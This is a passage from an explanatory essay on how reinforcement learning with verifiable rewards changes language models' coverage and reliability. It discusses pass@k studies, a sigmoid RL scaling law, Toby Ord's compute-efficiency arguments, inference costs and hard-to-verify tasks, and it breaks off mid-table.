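- Qwen may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the remainder for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model from reasoning towards retrieving stored answers.
- Clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, may favour habits the model already has. Qwen often reasons by writing code, and this habit may help it on mathematics.
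- Stronger models may simply tolerate random rewards better. Clipping may have too small an effect to explain the gains, and some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination because its training problems do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but that doesn't rule out contamination of the test problems. It proposes that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the role of the starting model by training two versions of OLMo-2 on identical attempts with identical random rewards. One version had about 0.1% more training text than the other. The outcomes differed, so the attempts and rewards can't account for the difference.

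The random-reward results are therefore weak evidence about RLVR in general, but they are a good reason to distrust results that rely on Qwen and old benchmarks, including sceptical ones. A base model that has memorised some of the answers will occasionally produce them, which raises its pass@k at large k and makes its curve cross the trained model's at a smaller k.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

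Guessing can also inflate a base model's coverage. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally guess without reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems that the base model solved, five out of six had at least one valid solution, leaving out one ambiguous case. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

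*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked reasoning on a much larger scale. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as successful only if both the final answer and the chain of thought are correct. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that the DAPO team had trained from it, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A smaller language model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its decisions on difficult problems by hand.

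The base model caught up as before on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 under the stricter measure. The 2025 result is more persuasive because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, another contest set, where the base model soon found valid solutions. Training did not improve results on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

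Wen and colleagues prove that rewarding correct answers improves reasoning on average if valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason validly and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the invalid ones. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Under GRPO, with large groups, an attempt with valid reasoning gets an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26)/0.44, or about +1.46, and one with invalid reasoning gets about −0.36. Training therefore makes valid reasoning more common, even though the verifier checks only the final answer.

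The process is slow and incomplete. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers that had valid reasoning began to rise in the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

These results weaken the claim that the base model could already solve everything the trained model can. They don't refute the view that training elicits existing abilities, because the proof concerns valid reasoning that the model already produces some of the time. The results also come from a single pair of models and depend on a judge that can make mistakes.

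Some researchers blame short training instead. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for longer and reported broader coverage and new reasoning patterns. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before real exploration could begin. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had low coverage, but they did not extend to every task. A crossing is common but not inevitable, since Wen and colleagues mention a model trained on mathematics and code, AceReason-Nemotron, that kept a statistically significant lead over its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts.

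### Combining skills

A model may be able to do every step of a problem and still almost never solve it. If it has an independent 30% chance of getting each of five steps right, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the chance for each step to 70%, the probability of completing all five rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether RLVR produces such jumps. They used invented algebraic systems so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 problems that each needed one operation, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five operations in a row. The models had never practised such chains, so any improvement had to come from combining what they had learned.

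Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps predicted performance on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. After training, the models could solve some problems they had effectively never solved before. But because training maximises the average reward, it can sacrifice a rarely useful skill to improve a common one.

Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability. They treat a problem as out of reach if a model fails all 128 attempts, which implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 2.3%. But a model with a true success rate of 0.24% would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the same change looks like elicitation of an existing ability. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts a model should get before a problem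 counts as out of reach.

The distinction between creating abilities and making them more reliable matters less as tasks get longer. A model that is 90% reliable at each step completes a chain of 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% reliability, it succeeds 37% of the time. Running a long task 38,000 times is impractical, so making each step more reliable would in practice let the model do something it couldn't do before. A base model's pass@k on short problems may therefore be a poor guide to what RLVR can eventually do on long ones. Real tasks differ from this calculation because models can correct their mistakes, and because one early error can spoil many later steps.

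Training on single operations still can't supply a missing idea. A model has to know how to do each step, or be able to discover it, and has to put the steps in the right order.

### Coverage can rise or fall

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) find that training gave the same models new abilities and made existing ones more reliable. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, on 48,000 mathematics problems. A second Qwen model was also trained on 5,000 programming problems. Each model went through 200 steps of GRPO, with 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, about 1.6 million rollouts in all. The researchers then sampled 1,024 answers to each test problem.

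For the Qwen model trained only on mathematics, the results were:

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

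Gemma's coverage fell on all three mathematics benchmarks. On BoxNet, its coverage rose from 16% to 30%, but its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. After training, it solved more BoxNet problems at least once but succeeded less often on some problems it could already solve.

In BoxNet, a task the models had not trained on, a model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. One problem required moving the blue box to a neighbouring square first. Gemma failed in all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards. Of the two plans that Cheng and colleagues compared, the earlier one delivered only the red box and the later one delivered all three boxes. Both were in the required format, so better formatting can't explain the difference between them.

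The AIME results are much less certain. Each contest has 30 problems, so one problem changes coverage by 3.3 points. After training, Qwen failed to solve two AIME 2024 problems that the base model had solved in 1,024 attempts, one of them three times and the other once. On AIME 2025, it solved two problems that the base model had not, one 24 times and the other once. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Qwen's gain of 17 problems out of 100 on BoxNet is harder to attribute to chance.

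The same study also included GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer options each. Qwen's coverage fell from 100% to 97.5% after training, but random guessing would also reach practically 100% in 1,024 attempts. The trained model must have kept choosing a wrong option on a few questions. Its answers had become less varied, which doesn't necessarily mean it had lost knowledge.

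After training, the model failed at some problems it had often solved before. One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The Qwen base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts by methods such as sorting the list first. After training on mathematics and code, it failed every time because all of its programs were too slow. On another programming problem, it went from no successes to 74. Overall, the trained model could no longer solve 22 of the 377 programming problems that the base model had solved, but it solved 12 that the base model had not, and pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

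### Reweighting strategies

To find out what had changed, Cheng and colleagues gave the same 240 questions to the base Qwen model and the one trained on mathematics, and collected 16 answers per question from each. A language model described the strategy behind each answer and grouped answers with the same approach, ignoring differences in notation or arithmetic. The base model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, compared with 2.66 for the trained model. On one programming question, the base model used three methods, and the trained model used the most common of these in all 16 answers.

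However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For instance, on a question about finding two patterns close together in a text, the base model always compared every pair of positions. The trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers.

This doesn't show that training invented those strategies, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7% figure isn't adjusted for this.

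Cheng and colleagues explain the results with a mathematical model in which a language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training shifts probability towards the strategies that worked, and the new preferences carry over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. If training goes on long enough, only the most favoured strategies survive, and they keep their original proportions. When the model carries out every valid strategy correctly, its new success rate on a problem is

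(base probability of strategies that are both favoured and valid) / (base probability of all favoured strategies)

Suppose a base model picks strategy A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and training favours B and C equally. A disappears, and the trained model picks B 90% of the time and C 10%. The success rate on a problem that only C can solve rises from 1% to 10%, so pass@16 rises from 15% to 81%. The success rate on a problem that only A can solve drops from 90% to zero.

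Reweighting can therefore raise or lower coverage without creating a new strategy. Pass@k depends most on problems that a model solves about once in k attempts, and a small shift in preferences can raise or lower the success rate on those problems. This explains why the evidence looked contradictory, and it means that rising coverage alone doesn't prove RLVR has created anything. Cheng and colleagues show that reweighting is enough to produce the observed pattern, but they assume a fixed list of strategies, so their model can't rule out the discovery of new ones.

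The account also predicts that training on one subject will help with some others and harm the rest, depending on which strategies they need. Pass@1 scores outside mathematics fit this prediction:

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
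| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

After training on the same problems, one model got better at planning and tool use and the other got worse. In one tool-use task, the Qwen base model made the single call that the task required. The trained version made the same call, but then invented further conversation and repeated the call, which made its answer wrong. A habit of continuing to work may help in mathematics but hurt on a task that needs only one call.

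Imitating a stronger model had more extreme effects. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen base model on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model. The fine-tuned model scored 63.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1% after RLVR in the same round of tests, but its scores fell to 18.8% on LiveCodeBench and 22.0% on IFEval. When Gemma was trained on the same solutions, it got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

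### From small open models to the frontier

Researchers need a model's parameters, and ideally its starting version, to make these comparisons. RLVR is also expensive, so most published studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters, as Wen and colleagues observe. These studies show that accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions, and that the result depends on the starting model and the training tasks. There is no obvious reason for these effects to disappear in larger models trained the same way.

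These experiments don't establish the limit for a leading company. Yue and colleagues used fewer than half a million rollouts in their own 450-step run, while DeepSeek used about 5.3 million for R1-Zero. A stronger base model occasionally solves harder problems, so it has more to learn from, and training on a wider range of tasks might preserve strategies that training on mathematics alone would suppress. In a later presentation, Yue and colleagues report finding the same pattern in a preliminary check on Mistral's Magistral-medium, which was close to the frontier in reasoning in mid-2025. Even so, they limit their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community. They suggest that more varied tasks, better exploration, feedback on intermediate steps and interaction with tools might overcome the limit.

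Evidence from the leading companies is thin. Meta has published pass@16 curves for its model Muse Spark, but 16 attempts are often too few to reveal a crossing. Nesov uses Yue and colleagues' results to argue for a slowdown. His argument requires the pattern they found to hold at a scale where outsiders have barely tested it.

A company can also raise the limit on what the model can do by fine-tuning on a trained model's correct answers and then running reinforcement learning again, as DeepSeek did with R1. Each round can start from a model that reliably does what the previous one did only occasionally, and combining those skills may let it solve harder problems. The original base model would then limit the first round more than later ones, as long as the company kept finding tasks on which the model sometimes succeeded.

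## How much more does each increase in reinforcement-learning compute buy?

A company with a steady supply of suitable tasks can keep running RLVR, but each further gain may cost more than the last. If the cost rises fast enough, progress from this source will become very slow even though the training still works as intended. Whether this happens depends on how much a model improves when the company multiplies its RL compute, the computation it uses for reinforcement learning. The public evidence consists of one large controlled study, some company charts and a long debate about how to interpret them.

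### A scaling law with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran the controlled study. It took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one AI chip running for an hour. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and every 100 steps the model made 16 attempts at each of them. Its average success rate followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

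R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, and R(C) is the success rate at that point. R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that midpoint.

Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and its ceiling is 0.60:

| Compute relative to the midpoint | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 2 |
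|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 1/4 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

With B at 1, quadrupling the compute from a quarter of the midpoint adds 9 points, and quadrupling it again adds another 9. The next quadrupling adds only 4, and the one after that adds about 1. Well past the midpoint, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 90% of the remaining gap, after which almost nothing is left to gain. Under the Chinchilla formula for pretraining, a tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining gap, and there is always a useful amount left to gain.

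The team tested the sigmoid by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and extending the curve to 100,000. The rest of the run followed the curve closely. The fitted ceiling was a success rate of 0.645. A power law, the shape researchers use for pretraining, did much worse. Fitted to nearly the same data, it implied that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the success rate was levelling off at around 65%. The sigmoid also worked for a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance up to 45,000.

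These extrapolations reach two to three times the fitted compute. The mathematics fits in Cheng and colleagues were likewise reliable to about twice the fitted compute. Nobody has shown that such a curve can predict the effect of a thousandfold increase.

### What moves the ceiling

The formula's 65% ceiling assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and Khatri and colleagues found that the training recipe also affects the ceiling. A 65% ceiling would be a serious problem for RLVR if it applied to every model.

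Their most striking example concerns numerical precision. Developers typically use different software to generate rollouts and to train on them, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO and similar algorithms rely on the ratio between these probabilities, so small errors distort the updates. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs suggest an error margin of about 0.02, so this was a real improvement. A researcher who saw only the original curve might have concluded that the model could never get past 52%.

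However, the gains from different fixes overlap. The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. When they removed the precision fix from it, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well, though Llama 4 Scout still benefited from the fix. Most other single changes to the recipe also left the ceiling roughly the same and mainly affected how quickly the model approached it.

Several changes beyond the basic algorithm raised the ceiling:

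- Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per problem, up from 14,000, slowed early progress but led to a higher final score.
- Larger batches of problems had a similar effect. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving even while scores on the held-out problems kept rising.
- Dropping a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time left more compute for problems it could still learn from.
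- Llama 4 Scout had a much higher ceiling than the smaller model, and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute.

The last result suggests that a company that has exhausted the gains from RLVR on one model may get more by starting from a better base model.

A company that reaches a ceiling can therefore change the model, the problems or the training recipe. The sigmoid doesn't establish a limit for the whole field, but it doesn't guarantee further improvements either. Researchers have to find each one, and short experiments can mislead them because some methods that led at small compute budgets fell behind at larger ones.

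### Straight lines from Meta and Microsoft

Companies often plot their results against training effort on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. A straight line on such a chart is called log-linear and means that every tenfold increase in training effort adds the same number of points.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports log-linear growth in both pass@1 and pass@16 during reinforcement learning. Pass@1 rises when a model becomes more reliable, and the rise in pass@16 suggests that Muse Spark did not become more reliable by losing the ability to solve problems it could solve occasionally. Both scores were measured on the training problems, where memorisation can raise scores, as it may have done in Yue and colleagues' experiment. But Meta also shows accuracy rising smoothly on tasks the model did not see in training, so memorisation can't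 be the whole explanation.

Two months later, Microsoft AI (2026) described a framework built for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. During training, Microsoft AI tested its model, MAI-Thinking-1, on the AIME 2025 contest and on hard programming problems from after January 2025.

These curves are good evidence that large-scale RLVR was still improving models in 2026, but much weaker evidence about how long it can continue. In the worked example with B at 1, the scores of 0.36, 0.45 and 0.54 lie on a straight line. A company that stopped at 0.54 would have seen no sign of the ceiling, even though the next quadrupling of compute brings less than half the usual gain.

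Meta also measures RL compute in training steps. A step takes more computation when the model writes longer answers, so a line that looks steep when plotted against steps may be flatter when plotted against computation.

### Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 charts

Performance can keep rising on the same trend as compute increases, but too slowly to be useful. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that this is the case for reinforcement learning. His argument starts from the chart OpenAI used to introduce o1.

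The chart's two panels plot accuracy on AIME against inference compute and RL compute, each over a roughly 100-fold range. Accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% with inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many factors of ten. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take about 10,000 times the RL compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute.

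That figure is rounded, since a rise of 33 points for each hundredfold increase would imply about 4,300 times the compute for a 60-point gain. But a second chart, from the launch of o3, gives a figure close to the rounded one. It combines the training of o1 and o3, and accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold.

Under this rule, ten times the RL compute is worth about three times the inference compute. Ord checks this by comparing finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reached the same accuracy with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 shows a similar advantage over o3 on two other benchmarks, but this comparison is less informative because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's RL compute. He notes only that another tenfold increase would fit the pattern.

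He then asks how much RL compute would match the step from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that the same gain would take about 1,000 times the inference compute. He again doubles the number of factors of ten, from three to six, which gives 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

This is the most quoted number in the argument and the least secure, because it is the square of an uncertain estimate. If the inference figure were 300 instead of 1,000, the RL figure would drop from 1,000,000 to 90,000. That would still be far out of reach, but the answer depends heavily on rough conversions between different tests and models.

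### The end of cheap reinforcement learning

If RL scales so poorly, it may seem odd that it improved models so much in 2025. Ord explains this by how little companies had been spending on it. When RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, a company can multiply it by ten and barely notice the bill. Once the two are equal, the same increase is very expensive:

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining compute | Total before | Total after ten times the RL | Increase in total cost |
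|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

The totals are in units of the pretraining cost. Ord estimates that companies had already increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training cost. They can't repeat this, because a further million-fold increase would multiply the total by hundreds of thousands.

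Companies have revealed little about where they fall in this table. Khatri and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek used about 3.75% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Using ten times as much RL compute would raise the total for pretraining and RL by only about a third, and using a hundred times as much would multiply the total by about 4.6. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but the chart had no numbers. Meta's account of Muse Spark does not give an RL share.

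In a November 2025 version of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord guesses that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal spending but were probably close. He allows for "another jump or two" in reasoning ability from RL runs 10 or 100 times larger, and expects cheap scaling to end there. Benchmark gains since October 2025 are therefore compatible with his argument, at least for a while.

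Even if each tenfold increase in RL compute keeps bringing the same gain, the increases will come less often. OpenAI launched o3 about seven months after announcing o1, and trained it with more than ten times as much RL compute. A company could make that jump by moving chips from other work while RL was a small part of its compute budget. Once RL is a large part, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute grows fivefold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Gains from additional RL compute would then arrive at less than half their earlier pace.

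Companies may still keep putting compute into RL. One commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* points out that some skills are hard to learn from existing text. For skills that models can learn either from text or through RL, it might be best to spend 5% of the budget on RL. But the commenter thinks the share could reach 70%, because skills that only RL can teach may be worth more than a small improvement in everything else.

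### At most one bit per attempt

To explain why RL is inefficient, Ord compares how much information, measured in bits, a model receives in pretraining and in RL. The comparison appears in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Even late in pretraining, when the model can already guess much of the text, each new token supplies about 3 bits.

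In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens before the verifier marks the attempt as a success or failure. That result carries at most one bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. If a long software task takes a million tokens, the information per token is about 3 million times less than in pretraining. An attempt yields a full bit on average only when the success rate is 50%. At 10%, it yields 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08, because the outcome is easier to predict.

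A constant disadvantage would not produce the shallow line in OpenAI's charts. If RL always needed 30,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing, it would start much further behind, but each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain as in pretraining. A commenter made this objection to *How Well Does RL Scale?*, and Ord agreed that his explanation didn't quite match the line's shape.

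The line would be shallower only if the information per unit of compute fell as training went on, which longer answers could cause. Ord notes that R1-Zero's answers grew roughly steadily, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which would make the line half as steep.

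The commenter thinks effects of this kind are real but smaller than Ord's estimate. In their view, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times the RL compute, rather than a million times. Developers could reduce the problem further by limiting the length of answers or creating more and better tasks. These figures are informed guesses, and no published experiment directly measures the exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute at the scale of a leading model.

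Ord acknowledges that bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a program works is useful to a model that has to write programs, whereas much of the information in web text concerns the exact wording of forgettable comments. A verifier that gives partial credit can also supply more than one bit. Ord suspects that the shortage of information mostly limits breadth, so a model may get very good at the tasks it practises without improving much at others.

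### How much weight can the charts bear?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the most detailed reply to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that extra inference compute often improves performance more than extra RL compute on tasks a model can already solve. It doubts the 10,000-fold figure, partly because the o1 chart has few data points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis.

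Ord's November version reproduces a later copy of the chart that gives relative compute, which confirms that both panels cover a hundredfold range. This makes the missing numbers less important, but outsiders still don't know the absolute amounts of compute or what else changed as it increased.

The reliance on AIME is harder to defend. Both RL charts use this one contest, where scores can't exceed 100% and the answers are easy to check. A move from 20% to 80% on AIME doesn't correspond to any fixed improvement in other work. Comparisons between finished models cover more tasks, but as a commenter pointed out under Ord's post, a new model may also have a better base, better fine-tuning and different test settings. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from RL, so these comparisons could make RL look either better or worse than it is.

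Better training recipes may also have increased the gain from each increase in RL compute. Epoch AI notes that ScaleRL's performance climbs more than twice as steeply as GRPO's in the comparison by Khatri and colleagues. ScaleRL's experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's, so the improvement may not fully carry over to that scale. OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL compute when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI thinks there has probably been considerable progress since then, much of it from better and more varied tasks.

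Slopes can vary widely. In one set of comparisons, ScaleRL had a B of about 2, which means that a run goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain on about four times the compute. On OpenAI's line, going from 20% to 80% on AIME takes thousands of times the compute. The percentages aren't equivalent, because the ScaleRL run levels off well below a perfect score and the fit leaves out the earliest part of training. Still, the ScaleRL curve soon flattens, while OpenAI's line continues over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI may have avoided an early ceiling by adding tasks and allowing longer answers as it went, in which case its line reflects several improvements and not just added compute.

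Ord's conclusion about cost is more robust than his exact exchange rate. If better methods made RL compute ten times as effective, the company would get the benefit of one tenfold increase without adding compute, but further gains would still require the increases in the table. Only a steeper line, or a continuing series of such improvements, would change the outlook for long.

### The bill for longer reasoning

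Ord's other main claim is that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer reasoning, which adds to inference costs. He bases this on comparing Anthropic's RL-trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he thinks it was probably built from. When their answers were the same length, Sonnet 3.7 did only a little better. Most of its higher score came from making good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

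Splitting the credit between training and longer answers is partly arbitrary, because it depends on which is counted first. Suppose a model scores 40% with short answers and 42% with long ones, and training raises these scores to 45% and 70%. If training is counted first, it adds 5 points and the longer answers add 25. If the longer answers are counted first, they add 2 points and training adds 28. Neither adds much without the other. A commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale?* makes the same point about real models, saying that an old model can't match a new one just by thinking for longer, because its performance levels off sooner. Ord accepts that training unlocks the longer reasoning. His concern is that a company needs both, and can spread the cost of training over its users but not the cost of reasoning.

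Higher inference bills may also reflect larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from inference scaling by comparing the cost of AI with the cost of human work on the same task. If a model spends $5 on a task that would cost $100 in wages, and its successor spends $50 on a task that would cost $1,000, the bill has grown tenfold but the saving is still 95%. The trend becomes unsustainable only if AI costs rise as a fraction of human costs. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from taking on larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, but its illustrative graphs use invented data and aren't evidence for this.

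The price of a given ability also falls quickly, by very roughly a factor of five to ten a year according to Epoch AI. For example, in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by less, about a factor of three in eight months, which is equivalent to a factor of five a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also reports rapid price declines on several kinds of benchmark, but notes that much of the progress at the top has depended on more expensive models.

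Part of the decline comes from distilling the long reasoning of expensive models into cheaper ones. The inference compute used for that reasoning is a running cost, but it also helps produce the next model. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so the cheaper models may be less capable than their scores suggest.

A gain doesn't always need more tokens than the last, because developers can also train models to be brief. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again to score higher.

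Falling prices make existing abilities cheaper, but new ones can still be expensive when they first appear. If the next large improvement needs 100 times the inference compute, and costs fall by a factor of five to ten each year, the new ability will take two to three years to cost what the old one does now. In his replies to commenters, Ord doubts that most people would pay the difference in the meantime. Many consumers pay around $1 a day, and he thinks companies could expect at most about $10 from them in the near future. A thousandfold increase would mean $1,000 a day. Businesses might pay much more for software or research that would otherwise take skilled staff weeks, so progress could continue for them after it had become too expensive for most consumers.

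Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a similar division for another reason: computing capacity will probably run short soon, particularly for AI agents that have to process a lot of text at once. The best models would become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller ones, which the article predicts will quickly catch up with today's best models.

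## Can the method reach work whose results are hard to check?

Extra RL compute is useful only if a company has suitable tasks to train on. The clearest gains so far have come in mathematics and code, where a program can usually tell a right answer from a wrong one. Most paid work can't be checked this way. A client may reject a logo or a business plan for reasons nobody could have written into a test beforehand. How far RLVR's gains can extend depends on whether it can train models to do such work.

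### No answer key

A simple verifier can reject a correct answer even when the question has a short, settled one. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) gives the example "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No". A program that looks for an exact match gives no reward to "Quantum physics is not deterministic", so training discourages a correct answer because of its wording.

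An essay or a building design has no single reference answer, and the merits of a research plan may take years to become clear. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI* uses the term "verification asymmetry" for the resulting pattern, in which progress is rapid where correctness is easy to check and limited where the check is weak or comes late.

### One reward after millions of tokens

Long tasks are difficult even when somebody can check the result. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates that training on mathematics and code uses 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer. The longer tasks that people hope to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million. A fixed budget then pays for far fewer attempts:

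| Tokens per attempt | Attempts from 10 billion tokens | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 12,500 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| 100 million | 100 | 12 |

Each attempt also reveals less about what the model did right, because GRPO credits every token in it equally. Working out which choices deserve the reward is called credit assignment. Suppose a model succeeds about half the time and makes a certain choice in half of its attempts. If that choice raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 400 attempts. In a longer task, where success depends on many more choices, each might add only 1 point, and detecting that takes about 40,000 attempts. If each attempt is also 100 times as long, the model has to generate 10,000 times as many tokens. The model learns about many choices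 from the same attempts, so it doesn't need this many new tokens for each choice, but the example illustrates how quickly the required computation can grow.

Long attempts also finish at different times. Either the chips sit idle until the slowest one ends, or training uses attempts from an older version of the model, which makes the updates less reliable. Lambert thinks researchers could overcome both problems, and notes that reinforcement learning is easier than pretraining to spread over several data centres. He still leans slightly pessimistic. In robotics, which has similar difficulties, the best systems don't come from reinforcement learning on the whole task.

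Companies can avoid some of this problem by training on the parts of a task. OpenAI says it trained Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, on browsing and tool-use tasks with the same methods as o1. Lambert infers that training made the model more reliable at individual steps, and that prompting and longer running times turned those steps into a long piece of work. Gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task, so this approach could make models much better at such tasks. It helps less when no single step is difficult but the whole depends on judgement, such as choosing which question to research.

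### Practice in one subject, improvement in another

A company wouldn't need a verifier for every field if practice in one improved performance in the rest. Xiao and colleagues provide a small test. They trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters either on 7,500 mathematics problems or on 50,000 university-level questions from other subjects, such as physics, biology and finance. With a rule-based verifier, the results were:

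| | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.6% | 42.0% | 21.0% |
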